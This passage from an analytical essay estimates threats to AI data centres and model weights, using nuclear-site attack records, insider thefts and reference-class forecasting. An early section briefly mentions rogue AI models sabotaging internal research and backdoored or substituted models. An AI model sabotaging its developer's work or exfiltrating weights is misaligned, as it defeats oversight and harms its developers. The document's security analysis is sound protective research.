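# Using Past Attacks and Insider Sabotage to Estimate Threats to AI Data Centres and Model Weights

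## The question, and why the answer has to be borrowed

A frontier AI data centre is a building or campus where a company trains and runs the most capable AI models. The largest hold hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They also hold model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

How likely is an attack on an AI data centre, and how likely is it to succeed? Counting past attacks on these sites and dividing by the years they have operated would give a poor estimate, because the sites are few and new and their owners publish little about security incidents. Analysts therefore turn to places with longer histories, such as nuclear plants, power grids and other guarded sites, and try to work out how much of that experience applies to a data centre.

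### Three losses

"An attack on a data centre" can mean at least three things, and each needs its own estimate.

The most straightforward threat is damage or shutdown, where someone burns or disables part of the site and the computing stops. The Soufan Center (2025), a security research group, reports that demonstrators in Nepal set fire to a data centre during street protests. The owner learns of a fire at once, and the press usually does too.

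Covert tampering leaves the site running. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on hidden backdoors in AI models, describes attackers who corrupt training data, substitute a doctored model, or introduce faults that slow a developer's training. Attackers can also tamper with equipment before it reaches the site. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists sabotage of a company's internal research separately from copying weights out, and includes both rogue employees and rogue AI models as possible saboteurs. The older industries' records can help estimate the threat from rogue employees, but not from rogue AI models.

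Stealing a model's weights spares the thief the cost of training it. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use a stolen model, the thief needs only its architecture, which may be possible to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run it, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, says a state could lose years of technological advantage if a rival stole weights.

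RAND studied only theft, not the integrity or availability of models. That division seems right because the attackers differ. An intelligence service that wants the weights has good reason to leave the building intact, while a crowd that wants to burn it down has no use for the weights. Theft is also harder to reverse than physical damage, since a company can rebuild a data hall but cannot retrieve a stolen copy. Theft and tampering are harder to notice too, because copying a file leaves the original in place and a tampered model may work normally for a long time. A list of known incidents will therefore be much more complete for damage than for tampering or theft, whatever their true frequencies.

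### Reference class, base rate and exposure

People often have to estimate a risk for something that has no history of its own. Suppose a family wants to know how likely a newly licensed teenager is to be in a fatal crash over the next year. The teenager has no driving record, so the family looks at other teenage drivers. Those drivers are the *reference class*, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to help estimate its risk. The *base rate* is how often the event occurs in that class per unit of exposure. *Exposure* is how much opportunity there is for the event, usually measured for drivers in miles driven.

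IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024 Teenagers* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the United States, has the numbers for 2022. Drivers aged 16 to 19 had 3,202 involvements in fatal crashes, and drivers aged 30 to 59 had 21,493. Going by the counts, the older group looks almost seven times as dangerous. But the teenagers drove about 42.7 billion miles and the older group about 1,132 billion. Dividing one by the other gives 7.5 involvements per 100 million miles for the teenagers and 1.9 for the older drivers, so mile for mile the teenagers' rate is nearly four times as high. For a teenager who drives 5,000 miles in the year:

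$$5{,}000 \times \frac{7.5}{100{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0004$$

or roughly 1 in 2,700.

That answer depends on the unit of exposure, the class of driver and the event counted. Per 100,000 people, the 2022 figures are 18.6 for ages 16 to 19 and 14.9 for ages 35 to 69, a gap of only about a quarter, because teenagers drive so little. Per 100 million miles, the rate is 9.2 for boys and 5.2 for girls. Weast notes in *Teenagers*, an overview for the same institute, that crash risk is particularly high in the first months after licensing, so the figure for all teenagers probably understates a beginner's risk. The teenage rate is about three times that of drivers aged 20 and over for fatal crashes, and over four times for crashes of all severities combined.

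For guarded sites, the usual unit of exposure is the site-year, which is one site operating for one year. Fifty plants running for twenty years add up to 1,000 site-years, so five incidents among them is a rate of 0.005 per site-year. This unit is crude because it gives a small site and a large one the same weight. For crimes by insiders (people with authorised access, such as employees, contractors and guards), the number of people with access might be a better measure, if anyone has published it.

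### Reference class forecasting

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, turned this way of reasoning into a five-step procedure. They distinguished case data, which is what a forecaster knows about the particular case, from base-rate data, which is how similar cases turned out, and argued that people rely mainly on case data even when it is scanty and unreliable. To correct for this, the forecaster picks a reference class, works out the spread of outcomes in it, makes an intuitive guess about the case at hand, and judges how well such guesses predict outcomes. The forecaster then moves the guess towards the class average, and moves it further when such guesses predict poorly. When little is known about an AI site's likely attackers, this procedure keeps the estimate close to the average of whatever class the analyst has chosen.

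Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes a shorter version called *reference class forecasting*, in which the forecaster chooses a class of past projects, establishes the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in that distribution. He retells Kahneman's story about a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, whose members guessed that they needed another 18 to 30 months. When asked how similar teams had fared, the team's curriculum expert recalled that about 40 percent had given up and none of the rest had finished in under seven years, but the team carried on and took eight years. In 2004 the UK government adopted the method for large transport projects, where rail schemes had cost on average 44.7 percent more than forecast.

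*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 papers and found mixed but on the whole favourable results for how well the method works. In one comparison it cites, the method outperformed the others only when the past projects resembled the new one closely enough. In another, narrowing the class to get closer matches left too few projects for a reliable answer.

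Nearly all of this evidence concerns costs and schedules. Attacks are harder to forecast because, while every finished project has a final cost, most years of observing a guarded site show only that nothing happened or that nobody noticed anything. Flyvbjerg also concedes that the method can miss unprecedented outcomes and that a suitable reference class is harder to find when the technology is new, and both warnings apply to AI sites.

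The alternative to using past cases is to imagine attacks one by one, which can make the risk seem either too low or too high. Kahneman and Tversky point out that a building opens on time only if there are no strikes, no late deliveries and no freak weather. Each of these problems is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be substantial. Similarly, a site with many improbable routes to a loss is less safe than it seems when each route is considered alone. But people can overestimate the risk of a detailed scenario, because it can feel likely even though every step in it has to succeed.

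For cases that look unique, Kahneman and Tversky also suggested estimating a quantity that can be compared across different cases. The cost of developing a novel product is hard to compare with anything, but the percentage by which development projects overrun their budgets is comparable across very different technologies. Similarly, an analyst can ask how often armed groups get inside well-guarded industrial sites, for which there are past cases, instead of how often they get inside AI data centres.

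### Attempt, entry and achieved goal

Incident counts often mix three stages of an attack. An *attempt* means someone has begun to act against a site, so a plot that nobody carried out does not count. *Entry* means the attacker has got past the site's security, on foot or through a network. An *achieved goal* means the attacker has done what they came to do, whether that was to stop the computing, tamper with a training run or take the weights.

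Some invented numbers show how far apart the stages can be. Take 100 sites over ten years, which is 1,000 site-years, and suppose they suffer 50 attempts. One attempt in five leads to entry, which makes ten entries. One entry in ten achieves its goal, which leaves a single loss. As rates:

$$\text{loss rate} = 0.05 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.001 \text{ per site-year}$$

Any one site would have an attempt about every 20 years and a loss about every 1,000 years. Counting attempts as losses would therefore overstate the danger by a factor of 50.

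The opposite mistake is to assume that the next attempt will fail because most do. Suppose 48 of the 50 attempts came from trespassers and amateurs with almost no chance of achieving anything serious, and two came from a state service that succeeds half the time. The expected number of losses is still about one, but nearly all of it comes from the state service, and the overall success rate of one in fifty describes neither group. Two more attempts by the state service would double the expected losses, while twice as many trespassers would hardly change them.

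The three stages do not fit insiders, who already have access and so skip the entry stage. With the other numbers unchanged, their loss rate is 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.005 per site-year, five times the outsiders' rate. The real attempt rate for insiders is surely different, but the effect of removing a stage is reason enough to count them separately.

### Why AI sites cannot supply their own rate

The first difficulty is the small number of site-years. Suppose that 20 frontier sites have each run for two years, giving 40 site-years. If the true rate of serious attacks were one per 100 site-years, the chance of seeing none would be 0.99 to the power of 40, or about 67 percent. If the rate were five times as high, the chance would still be about 13 percent. So seeing no serious attacks in 40 site-years is not enough to distinguish a fairly safe kind of site from a rather dangerous one.

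The record for model weights is not quite empty. In 2024 RAND pointed to one leak, or two on a looser count, of a model that was then among the best in the world, and nobody could undo it. One or two cases are too few to estimate a rate precisely, and a leak does not necessarily involve an outside attacker.

Growth in the number of sites makes the incident count less complete. If the number doubles each year, from 5 to 10 to 20 to 40, the four years supply 75 site-years of exposure, and 40 of those fall in the last year. More than half of the exposure is then too recent for slow-to-surface incidents to have appeared. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that Chinese state-sponsored hackers have stayed inside critical US networks undetected for months or even years. A similar intruder who broke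 into an AI data centre last year would probably be missing from this year's count.

AI data centres are also changing while the record of incidents builds up. According to IAPS, their US operators raised spending on physical assets by 40 percent between 2022 and 2024 and planned to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, most of it in AI data centres. An incident rate from the early sites therefore describes smaller targets with less valuable contents, which probably interested attackers less. When IAPS wrote, most AI companies also had no duty to report security incidents, so outsiders cannot safely assume that a lack of reports means a lack of incidents.

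Using data from older industries helps with the shortage of site-years. It doesn't solve the problem of unreported incidents, which older industries also have, and it adds the problem of choosing among several plausible reference classes that may give very different answers.

### The order of the work

An analyst who borrows a rate has five jobs, and mistakes in the early ones carry through to the later ones.

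1. Collect incidents and code them under stated rules, as the compilers of a database of attacks on nuclear facilities have done. The rules settle what counts as an incident and how far it got.
2. Correct for what is missing, since owners hide some incidents and never discover others.
3. Estimate a rate per unit of exposure, with a range around it. When the count is three or four, the range matters more than the central figure.
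4. Carry the rate over to an AI site, adjusting for differences in the target, its defences and the people who might attack it.
5. Use the result. With the invented rate of 0.001 losses per site-year, a loss worth $1 billion has an expected cost of $1 million a year, which is a starting point for deciding what to spend on protection. For damage to a building that may be good enough. For stolen weights it is much shakier, because nobody has a reliable price for the loss and the attackers most likely to succeed may be absent from the record that produced the rate.

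## Building an incident database: attacks on nuclear facilities

The Nuclear Facilities Attack Database (NuFAD) lists 80 attacks, thefts, break-ins and plots against nuclear sites between 1961 and 2014. Researchers at the University of Maryland's National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism (START) compiled it from public sources. According to the project's home page, *Nuclear Facility Attack Database*, they wanted to study the terrorist threat to nuclear sites but found no systematic public data, only anecdotes, unsubstantiated reports and vague references.

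Nuclear sites are a natural first comparison for AI data centres because they have fences and guards, hold something that outsiders might want to steal or destroy, and have a record of attacks going back decades. NuFAD is also short enough to check entry by entry and see how much the total depends on its compilers' choices.

### Finding the cases

The researchers began with START's existing Radiological and Nuclear Non-State Adversaries Database, which lists 45 perpetrators, according to START's *Database Spotlight*. It yielded only ten cases that concerned the security of nuclear sites. According to START's user guide, *The Nuclear Facilities Attack Database*, the researchers next tried academic and government literature, which had a lot on planning nuclear security but mentioned particular incidents only occasionally. They then turned to press archives, which became their main source.

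A list built this way contains only the incidents that journalists heard about and thought worth reporting. A protest by sixty people on the grounds of a reactor will make the news the same day, but a valve that someone closed on purpose may never be reported. START also found plenty of information on the most recent 25 years and much less on earlier ones, so an apparent rise in incidents could partly be due to increased coverage.

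A printed version of the case list appears as an annex to Halverson, Ackerman and Hoodjer (2018), *Evolving Security Threats and Advanced Security Technologies*, a report for the World Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS). Halverson and Ackerman created NuFAD, so the WINS report is not an independent check on it. They revised the list from their earlier chapter, *Attacking Nuclear Facilities* (Ackerman and Halverson, 2016), dropping four cases and adding four others. The annex therefore still has 80 entries, the last from 2016. The authors expected to publish an expanded database in 2018, but in July 2026 START's page still offered a "beta release" of 80 cases ending in 2014.

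### Deciding which cases belong

NuFAD covers sites that hold, or were designed to hold, fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. About half the entries in the annex concern power plants, and the rest concern laboratories, fuel factories, shipyards, missile sites and air bases. To qualify, a case had to involve an actual or seriously planned attempt to compromise a site's security. An at least minimally credible source also had to report it in enough detail to fill in several fields of a standard profile.

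START excluded a case if the site clearly held no nuclear material at the time. If the researchers were unsure, they kept the case and recorded their doubt in its veracity rating, a grade for how well the incident is corroborated. They made exceptions for two unfinished power plants, Lemoniz in Spain and Bataan in the Philippines. Neither plant had fuel when attackers bombed it, but the attacks contributed to the decisions to abandon them.

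That choice is sensible for a history of attacks on the nuclear industry, but it has a large effect on some of the counts. Lemoniz and Bataan account for five of the annex's 80 entries, and those five make up about a third of the roughly 15 armed attacks that outsiders carried out before 1990. The annex also describes several other targets as unfinished, including Atucha in Argentina in 1973 and the Superphénix reactor in France in 1982, but START's guide names only Lemoniz and Bataan as exceptions. Perhaps the researchers could not tell whether fuel had already reached the others.

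An attack rate should count incidents and exposure over the same plants and periods. If exposure means years of reactor operation, an attack on a plant that never opened adds an incident but no exposure, which makes the rate too high. The analyst can leave such plants out or count years of construction as exposure too. A database of attacks on AI data centres would need a similar rule, because a fire at a half-built campus with no chips differs from a fire at a working one.

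### Coding each case

Coding means giving each case a value on a fixed set of variables, so that a user can sort and count. NuFAD's main variable is the incident type:

- *Assault* is an armed incursion that does not aim to take nuclear material.
- *Sabotage* is an act by an insider, usually covert, that does not aim at theft.
- *Theft* is an attempt to remove nuclear material illicitly.
- *Breach* is physical entry past a site's security without violence or intent to steal.
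- *Unknown* covers cases where the researchers could not determine the type.

The coder also marks a case "plot only" if the perpetrators planned an attack and apparently meant to carry it out, but took no physical action against the site. When a case fits two types, the coder picks the more salient one.

The *success* variable records whether the intruders seem to have achieved their goal. START considered counting anyone who got past any of the site's security as successful, but found that this overlapped too much with the plot-only mark. Goals vary widely, from protesters who want a photograph of their banner on a reactor to bombers who want to stop a plant from opening. An overall success rate would combine these different goals and mostly reflect how many protests the list contains.

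For *motive*, the researchers added a new category whenever a case did not fit the existing ones. This suits the categories to the material, but a coder who adds one late has to check whether earlier cases belong in it. The researchers recorded only one motive per case, again the most salient. The University of Maryland's *SMICI Codebook v1.3.1* (2023), for a later database, keeps more of the information by having coders choose the most salient motive and list all the others in a notes field.

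The *insider* variable can be yes, no or unknown. Coders used "unknown" only when they suspected that an insider had taken part or were especially unsure. They could therefore have marked a case "no" when there was no evidence either way, which would make the share of insider cases too low.

The veracity rating, from 1 to 3, combines how reliable the sources are, how many of them agree, and how much evidence supports the account. The rating matters for entries such as the reported theft of two nuclear warheads from a Russian assembly plant in 1993, which would be among the most serious events listed if it happened as described. But the web version doesn't let users filter by veracity and the WINS annex omits the ratings, so weakly sourced cases count as much as well-documented ones.

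Finally, a *threat level* separates incidents that could have led to severe harm from those, such as protests, whose perpetrators clearly never meant to harm the public. START concedes that the choice is subjective. The level is also a judgement about the people involved, and is a poor guide to the site's defences because even a harmless group can expose a serious weakness.

### What the 80 cases contain

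Halverson and colleagues attribute 25 percent of the cases to criminals, 16 percent to environmentalists, 14 percent to left-wing or separatist extremists, 10 percent to left-wing or anti-nuclear activists, and 9 percent to jihadists. The remaining cases, about a quarter, had other or unknown motives. In 38 cases the perpetrators intended violence, and 26 of those appear to be terrorist plots. The other 12 involved criminals seeking money or people whose motives are unknown.

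A footnote in the same report instead refers to 35 plots with violent intentions, eight of which never got beyond planning. The report doesn't explain the discrepancy, and readers can't resolve it because the annex doesn't mark which cases were considered violent. The 35 may date from before the four cases were swapped, but that is a guess. The number of violent cases in which somebody acted is therefore either 30 or 27. The difference hardly matters for violence in general, but the subsets an analyst is likely to want, such as armed attackers getting inside a site, contain only a handful of cases, so an error of three could double or halve the estimate.

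Known insiders took part in a quarter of all cases. About six other cases involved deliberate tampering inside a plant by an unidentified person. If insiders were responsible for all of those, the share would be closer to a third.

The annex describes the cases but does not give their incident types. I made the counts below by applying START's definitions to the 80 descriptions, and START's own coding may differ.

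| Incident type | Before 1990 | 1990–1999 | 2000–2016 | Total | Of which plot only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 16 | 3 | 12 | 31 | 7 |
| Sabotage | 7 | 3 | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| Theft | 1 | 16 | 1 | 18 | 1 |
| Breach | 2 | 2 | 12 | 16 | 0 |
| Unknown | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 26 | 24 | 30 | 80 | 8 |

Several of these incidents could have been classified differently. Two entries, in which a soldier and a guard shot colleagues, count as sabotage because START's definition covers any insider act not aimed at theft, although few people would call a shooting sabotage. The unidentified tamperers count as insiders. The 1997 break-in at Russia's Kursk power plant counts as a breach because the five men were unarmed, even though they hoped to disable the reactor. Moving the shootings and the Kursk break-in to assault would raise that row from 31 to 34. Assault also includes bombs and rockets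 from outside the fence, which are not incursions but fit no other category. The tally includes eight plots, as does the WINS footnote, but they may not be the same eight.

The mix of incidents changes sharply between periods. Before 1990 the list is mostly bombings and armed raids, many by left-wing and separatist groups. In the 1990s two-thirds of the entries are thefts, nearly all from sites in the former Soviet Union. After 2000 the thefts almost disappear, and peaceful breaches are as common as assaults and assault plots combined.

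Halverson and colleagues describe a similar shift among terrorists. In all 15 terrorist cases before 1990, and in all but two since, the perpetrators' ideology matched the dominant kind of terrorism at the time. The earlier groups attacked sites in their home territory and had considerable success. The more recent, mainly religious groups mostly planned attacks far from their bases, in Europe and Australia, and failed. Halverson and colleagues also think that the earlier groups generally avoided risking a radiation release, because mass casualties would have driven away supporters, and they see less consistent restraint in recent plots. They admit there are too few cases to be sure.

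So the overall shares don't describe any actual period very well. The 25 percent share for criminals mainly reflects conditions in Russia after the Soviet collapse. An analyst who used it as the probability that criminals will be behind the next incident at a guarded site would be assuming that those conditions still hold. Using only the recent cases avoids this assumption but leaves a smaller sample, the same trade-off that Cantarelli and colleagues found in forecasts of project costs.

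Totals also change meaning as other people repeat them. The National Academies' *New Dynamics in Nuclear Terrorism Pose New Risks* (2024) cites NuFAD for "over 80 attacks on nuclear facilities" since 1963, mostly by malicious actors rather than protesters. The claim about malicious actors is consistent with the motive shares, but the database has 80 cases, starts in 1961, and includes plots that nobody carried out and protests that hurt nobody. By the tally above, outsiders carried out 24 assaults. Dividing all 80 cases by years of exposure would therefore give a rate of outsider assaults more than three times too high.

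*50 Years of Terrorism against the Nuclear Industry* gives another total, reviewing 91 incidents from START's Global Terrorism Database. Although that database is much larger, Halverson and colleagues believe it under-reports attacks on nuclear sites, partly because of its inclusion rules.

The annex is careful, but it misdates at least one attack. It places a mortar attack on a nuclear site at Dera Ghazi Khan in Pakistan in May 2008, but the news article it cites is from May 2006. The error doesn't affect the table, since both years fall in the same period, but it would affect a year-by-year analysis. It was noticed only because the annex gives its source for that entry.

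### Hard cases and the unit of count

NuFAD sometimes counts a series of events as one case. In 1992 an engineer at a research institute in Podolsk, Russia, took small amounts of highly enriched uranium home on more than twenty occasions over five months, and NuFAD counts these thefts as one case. It also has a single case for the unidentified drones that flew over 13 French nuclear sites on at least 15 occasions in the autumn of 2014, together with at least one similar flight over Doel in Belgium. But it counts two cases for the Greenpeace activists' entry into two Swedish plants, Ringhals and Forsmark, on the same day in October 2012.

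START's guide has no rule for where one incident ends and the next begins, although START's codebook for the Global Terrorism Database does define a single incident. The total depends heavily on which rule is used. Counting every occasion separately in just the Podolsk and drone entries would raise it from 80 to at least 115. Counting each campaign as one incident would lower it to 71, if Greenpeace's seven entries are treated as one campaign and the four attacks by the Basque separatist group ETA as another.

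The right unit to count depends on the question. Podolsk is one case for estimating how often employees turn to theft, because one man made one decision and kept acting on it. But for estimating how well a site detects material leaving, it provides more than twenty cases, since the site apparently missed the theft each time. The drone flights are harder to count because nobody knows whether one group was behind all of them. If one was, fifteen flights are little better than one as evidence of how many groups are interested in nuclear sites. An employee who copied model weights a piece at a time over several months would raise the same problem as Podolsk, so a database for AI sites should record both the number of perpetrators and the number of separate acts.

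A case at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in February 1993 is difficult for other reasons. A man who had recently left a psychiatric ward drove through the gates and into the door of the turbine building, then spent four hours inside before anyone found him. He was unarmed and never reached the areas that the plant considered vital. The codes might go like this:

- *Type*: breach, since he had no weapon and took nothing. A stricter coder might object that crashing a car through a gate is violent.
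- *Motive*: personal, if the scheme has such a category, and otherwise unknown. He had no evident cause.
- *Insider*: no.
- *Success*: unknown, because nobody can say whether he achieved a goal without knowing what it was.
- *Threat level*: lower, going by his apparent intentions.

Each of those codes is defensible, but together they make the case look trivial, even though someone with no training or plan got a car inside a nuclear plant and stayed hidden for hours. An analyst studying terrorists would probably filter this case out, but it is useful for studying perimeters and searches.

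### Outsiders who attacked or got in

The best-known cases involving outsiders fall into four groups, each of which raises a different problem for counting incidents.

In January 1982 someone fired five anti-tank rockets at Superphénix, a reactor under construction in south-eastern France. The rockets did minor damage and the attacker escaped. Nobody entered the site, so fences and guards at the gate did not affect the result. The sequence of attempt, entry and achieved goal therefore has no entry stage in this case, as with insiders.

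Sources also disagree about who carried out the attack. Halverson and colleagues name a member of a pacifist and ecologist committee as the likely attacker. The World Nuclear Association's *Security of Nuclear Facilities and Material* attributes the attack to associates of the Red Army Faction, a West German left-wing terrorist group. The motive could therefore be classed as environmental or anti-nuclear, or as left-wing extremism. Reclassifying one case in 80 changes a category's share by only about one percentage point, but it matters more to someone asking whether environmental activists ever use heavy weapons, because there are so few such cases.

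The attack on Pelindaba, a nuclear site near Pretoria, South Africa, is probably the most serious armed entry in the record. In November 2007, eight armed men in two groups attacked different parts of the perimeter. One group exchanged fire with a guard and withdrew. The other reached the emergency control centre, shot a member of staff and left after 45 minutes. The security force took 24 minutes to respond, 21 minutes longer than expected, and did not encounter this second group. The annex lists three later arrests but no motive.

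Without knowing the motive, the coder has to guess at two of the most important variables, the type of attack and whether it succeeded. If the men came for nuclear material, the incident was an attempted theft that failed. Otherwise it was an assault, which may or may not have succeeded. The coder can avoid this problem by recording how far the men got, which witnesses and cameras can establish, instead of what they wanted. START did record how far each intruder penetrated, but the web version does not include that variable.

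Pelindaba is one of only seven assaults by outsiders in the annex after 1999, and the seven vary widely in severity. Gunmen clearly got inside in three of them, at Pelindaba, at Pakistan's Minhas air base in 2012, and at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee in 2013, where a man shot at a guard and fled. At Minhas, which allegedly houses nuclear warheads, about nine militants fought the base's security force for five hours but never reached any nuclear material. The other four attacks were a bomb that never went off near a Japanese uranium plant (its maker had not started the timer), a bombing at a Russian institute that probably arose from a feud between criminals, the mortar attack in Pakistan, and rockets fired towards Israel's Dimona research centre.

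In July 2012, three elderly peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, got through several fences at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, which stores highly enriched uranium for the US government. They vandalised the site and stayed for two hours before anyone stopped them. Halverson and colleagues blame a poor security culture and defective equipment. Under START's scheme, this is a breach with an anti-nuclear motive and presumably a low threat level, which groups it with banner hangings.

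Protesters were behind all 12 breaches since 2000, and Greenpeace was behind seven of them. Those seven took place between February 2011 and March 2014, at three French plants, three Swedish plants and one Spanish plant. The number of activists ranged from a single paraglider pilot at Bugey to about 60 people at Fessenheim, both in France. The apparent rise in breaches therefore largely reflects one organisation's campaign. A rate calculated from those three years would be much too high for a period without a campaign, while averaging over the whole record would underestimate breaches during one.

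### What a peaceful breach shows about an armed one

Protesters get into nuclear sites fairly often, and people who worry about terrorism cite these intrusions as a warning. *Nuclear Terrorism*, a paper from the Austrian government ministry BMK, describes activists setting off fireworks close to stored spent fuel at Cattenom in France, then immediately discusses the consequences of a successful attack. The implied argument is that if unarmed protesters can get that far, armed people with explosives could too.

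The argument has some force for the perimeter. If fifty activists can cross a fence, five attackers probably can too, and attackers have more reason to invest in training or equipment. Whether the argument holds beyond the perimeter depends on why nobody stopped the activists.

Intruders sometimes went unnoticed or unchallenged. At Y-12 the activists were on site for two hours. At Sizewell B in England in 2002, about 150 protesters spent 25 minutes inside before two guards confronted them. These breaches are good evidence about detection and response speed because the intruders' peaceful intentions made little difference in the early stages, when guards who hadn't seen them couldn't have been treating them gently. An armed group would probably have had the same delay, at least until it started shooting or set off an explosion.

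In other cases the guards noticed the intruders and held back. At Nogent in France in 2011, security staff immediately detected nine Greenpeace activists and followed them, but the activists still climbed a reactor building and unfurled banners. If the guards could see that these were protesters, letting them climb may have been the right decision, and the incident is almost no evidence of how the same guards would have responded to people carrying rifles. Coding Nogent and Y-12 identically, as successful breaches by anti-nuclear activists, would omit whether the guards deliberately held back, which determines whether the case can be applied to AI data centres.

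An intruder who gets past the perimeter is also still far from doing serious damage. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism Threats* (2024) explains that nuclear sites have graded areas, with more barriers and controls around the vital equipment and nuclear material than around the grounds, and that some have an armed response force. Protesters rarely test the inner layers because a banner is easier to see on the outside of a cooling tower. After the 2011 protest at Cofrentes, the Spanish authorities said that vital parts of the plant were never at risk. The activists' success neither contradicts nor confirms this, because nobody tried to reach those parts. However, Halverson and colleagues report that a substantial number of intruders, counting violent and peaceful ones together, got into vital operational areas, so the inner layers have not always kept intruders out.

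The 16 breaches in the tally can't be used to calculate a success rate, because a case counts as a breach only if somebody physically got past the site's security. Protesters whom guards turned back at the fence are mostly missing, because a failed protest is a minor news story and hard to fit into NuFAD's types. The annex does include one failed break-in, at Pelindaba in 2012, but nothing is known about the intruders, so it is counted under "unknown". The record can therefore show that entry is possible, and sometimes how long the response took. To estimate how often attempts at entry succeed, an analyst would need the sites' own logs of people they stopped.

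Peaceful breaches are also relevant to armed attacks because, as Halverson and colleagues point out, attackers could pose as protesters. This leaves guards unsure how to react to a crowd at the fence. Guards who are used to handling protests gently could give such attackers the same extra minutes they give real protesters. None of the 80 descriptions in the annex clearly shows an armed group posing as protesters, so the size of the risk is a matter of judgement.

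## Insider sabotage and theft

Insider cases can be harder to classify than armed raids, because a plant's operators may discover damage or missing material without ever learning who was responsible.

### Sabotage at nuclear plants

In the clearest case, a temporary worker named Rodney Wilkinson set off bombs at South Africa's Koeberg nuclear power station in December 1982, before the plant had begun operating. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) calls it the most spectacular known case of nuclear sabotage. Wilkinson had stolen the plant's blueprints during an earlier job there and taken them to the African National Congress (ANC), which was fighting apartheid. The ANC then encouraged and trained him to carry out the attack himself, according to *A New Approach to Insider Threat Mitigation*, a paper by Camp and Williams from Sandia National Laboratories in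 the United States.

The Koeberg bombing belongs in two reference classes. It is sabotage under START's definitions because an insider did it, but it was also part of an armed campaign by the ANC, an outside organisation that claimed responsibility at once. An analyst who estimates separate rates for insiders and organised groups, then adds them, will count the bombing twice unless the database has a field for insiders with outside help. The right code also changed over time, because the public did not learn who had planted the bombs until 1995. Anyone coding the case in 1990 would have seen an ANC attack with no confirmed insider.

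The record of tampering at US reactors is much vaguer. Bunn and Sagan cite a study by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which the press reported in 1983. It found 32 "possibly deliberate damaging acts" at 24 reactors and construction sites between 1974 and 1980, and attributed most of them to insiders. By START's definitions, NuFAD lists only about seven acts of sabotage worldwide before 1990. The counts probably differ so much because the NRC included acts that may have been accidents, while NuFAD includes only cases that a credible source describes in some detail.

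The exposure should also include sites where nothing happened, not just the 24 where something did. If there were, say, 150 reactors and construction sites over those seven years, the rate would be 32 acts in 1,050 site-years, or 0.03 per site-year. Counting only the 24 affected sites would give 0.19, more than six times as high.

*Insider Crime*, a RAND study by Hoffman, Meyer and colleagues (1990), includes a case of vandalism at a commercial nuclear plant by two veterans of the navy's nuclear service who had passed thorough screening. Yet it also states that, according to the public record, insiders had not yet played a critical role in a crime against a nuclear facility. Hoffman, Meyer and colleagues may have considered the vandalism too minor to count. Reading their statement as a count of zero would miss at least one case, and many more if most of the NRC's 32 acts were deliberate.

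The two most recent cases have no known culprit. At San Onofre in California in 2012, someone seems to have tampered with a backup generator while the plant was not running. Bunn and Sagan describe this as "apparent insider sabotage", but the company's investigation reported only "evidence of potential tampering". Counting it as insider sabotage therefore requires inferring that the act was deliberate and that an insider did it.

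In 2014, sabotage shut down a reactor at Doel in Belgium, and investigators never identified who did it. Camp and Williams list the culprit as an unknown insider, possibly with a grievance or an ideological motive. They also mention a possible link to Islamist extremists, because video footage of another Belgian nuclear site was found in a suspected militant's apartment. This is weak evidence, since the footage doesn't connect anyone to the damage at Doel. A careful coder would record insider involvement as probable, if the scheme allows it, and the motive as unknown.

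### Thefts after the Soviet collapse

Halverson and colleagues note that insiders were especially prominent at former Soviet sites in the early 1990s. Those sites account for most of the 16 thefts NuFAD records from the 1990s.

Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at Podolsk, took home about 1.5 kilograms of uranium over more than twenty occasions. He had worked there for many years and, according to Camp and Williams, wanted to buy a new stove and refrigerator. In July 1993, thieves took 1.8 kilograms of uranium fuel from the Andreeva Guba naval base with the complicity of a guard, according to *Andreeva Guba*, a page from the American documentary series *Frontline*.

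Some of the other thefts are harder to code as insider cases. *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents*, an online list of cases, describes the theft of about 4.5 kilograms of enriched uranium from the Sevmorput shipyard near Murmansk in November 1993. Police arrested three people, two of them naval officers, and a court acquitted one of the three. The officers count as insiders only if they had authorised access to the shipyard's fuel store, and the list doesn't show whether they did.

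The same list includes a seizure in St Petersburg in March 1994 of about 3 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, allegedly from a plant at Elektrostal, near Moscow. The Moscow Times' *Petersburg Arrests 3 for Trying to Sell Uranium* puts the amount at 2 kilograms. It also reports that the authorities accused a plant employee of stealing the uranium in the spring of 1992 and sending his son to sell it two years later. A coder could therefore date the theft to 1992, when it allegedly took place, or to 1994, when it was discovered. An annual rate should use the date of the act.

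These thefts had a common cause, an economic shock that affected the whole industry at once. Three of the seven nuclear and radiological cases that Camp and Williams studied followed pay cuts after the Soviet collapse. In one, a group of employees at the Elektrokhimpribor plant diverted valuable isotopes, and colleagues excused them, saying there was no other way to make money. Sixteen thefts in the 1990s are therefore much weaker evidence about employees in general than sixteen spread over different countries and decades would be.

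NuFAD probably contains only a small part of what went missing. In The Moscow Times' *Ministry Says Low Grade Nuclear Thefts Up*, a Russian Interior Ministry general gives 27 thefts of radioactive material for 1993, 16 for 1994, and nine for the first nine months of 1995. The total of 52 in under three years is more than three times NuFAD's total for the whole decade. The ministry counted all kinds of radioactive material, including sources used in industrial instruments, which helps explain the difference. Officials said at the same press conference that thefts had risen considerably, but their annual figures fall. The officials may have been comparing with the years before 1993.

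### Is every nuclear theft an inside job?

Bunn and Sagan claim that insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known, and that there is "every reason to believe" they committed the others too. The argument has three steps, the last of which they leave unstated:

1. In every theft with known circumstances, an insider took the material or helped someone else take it.
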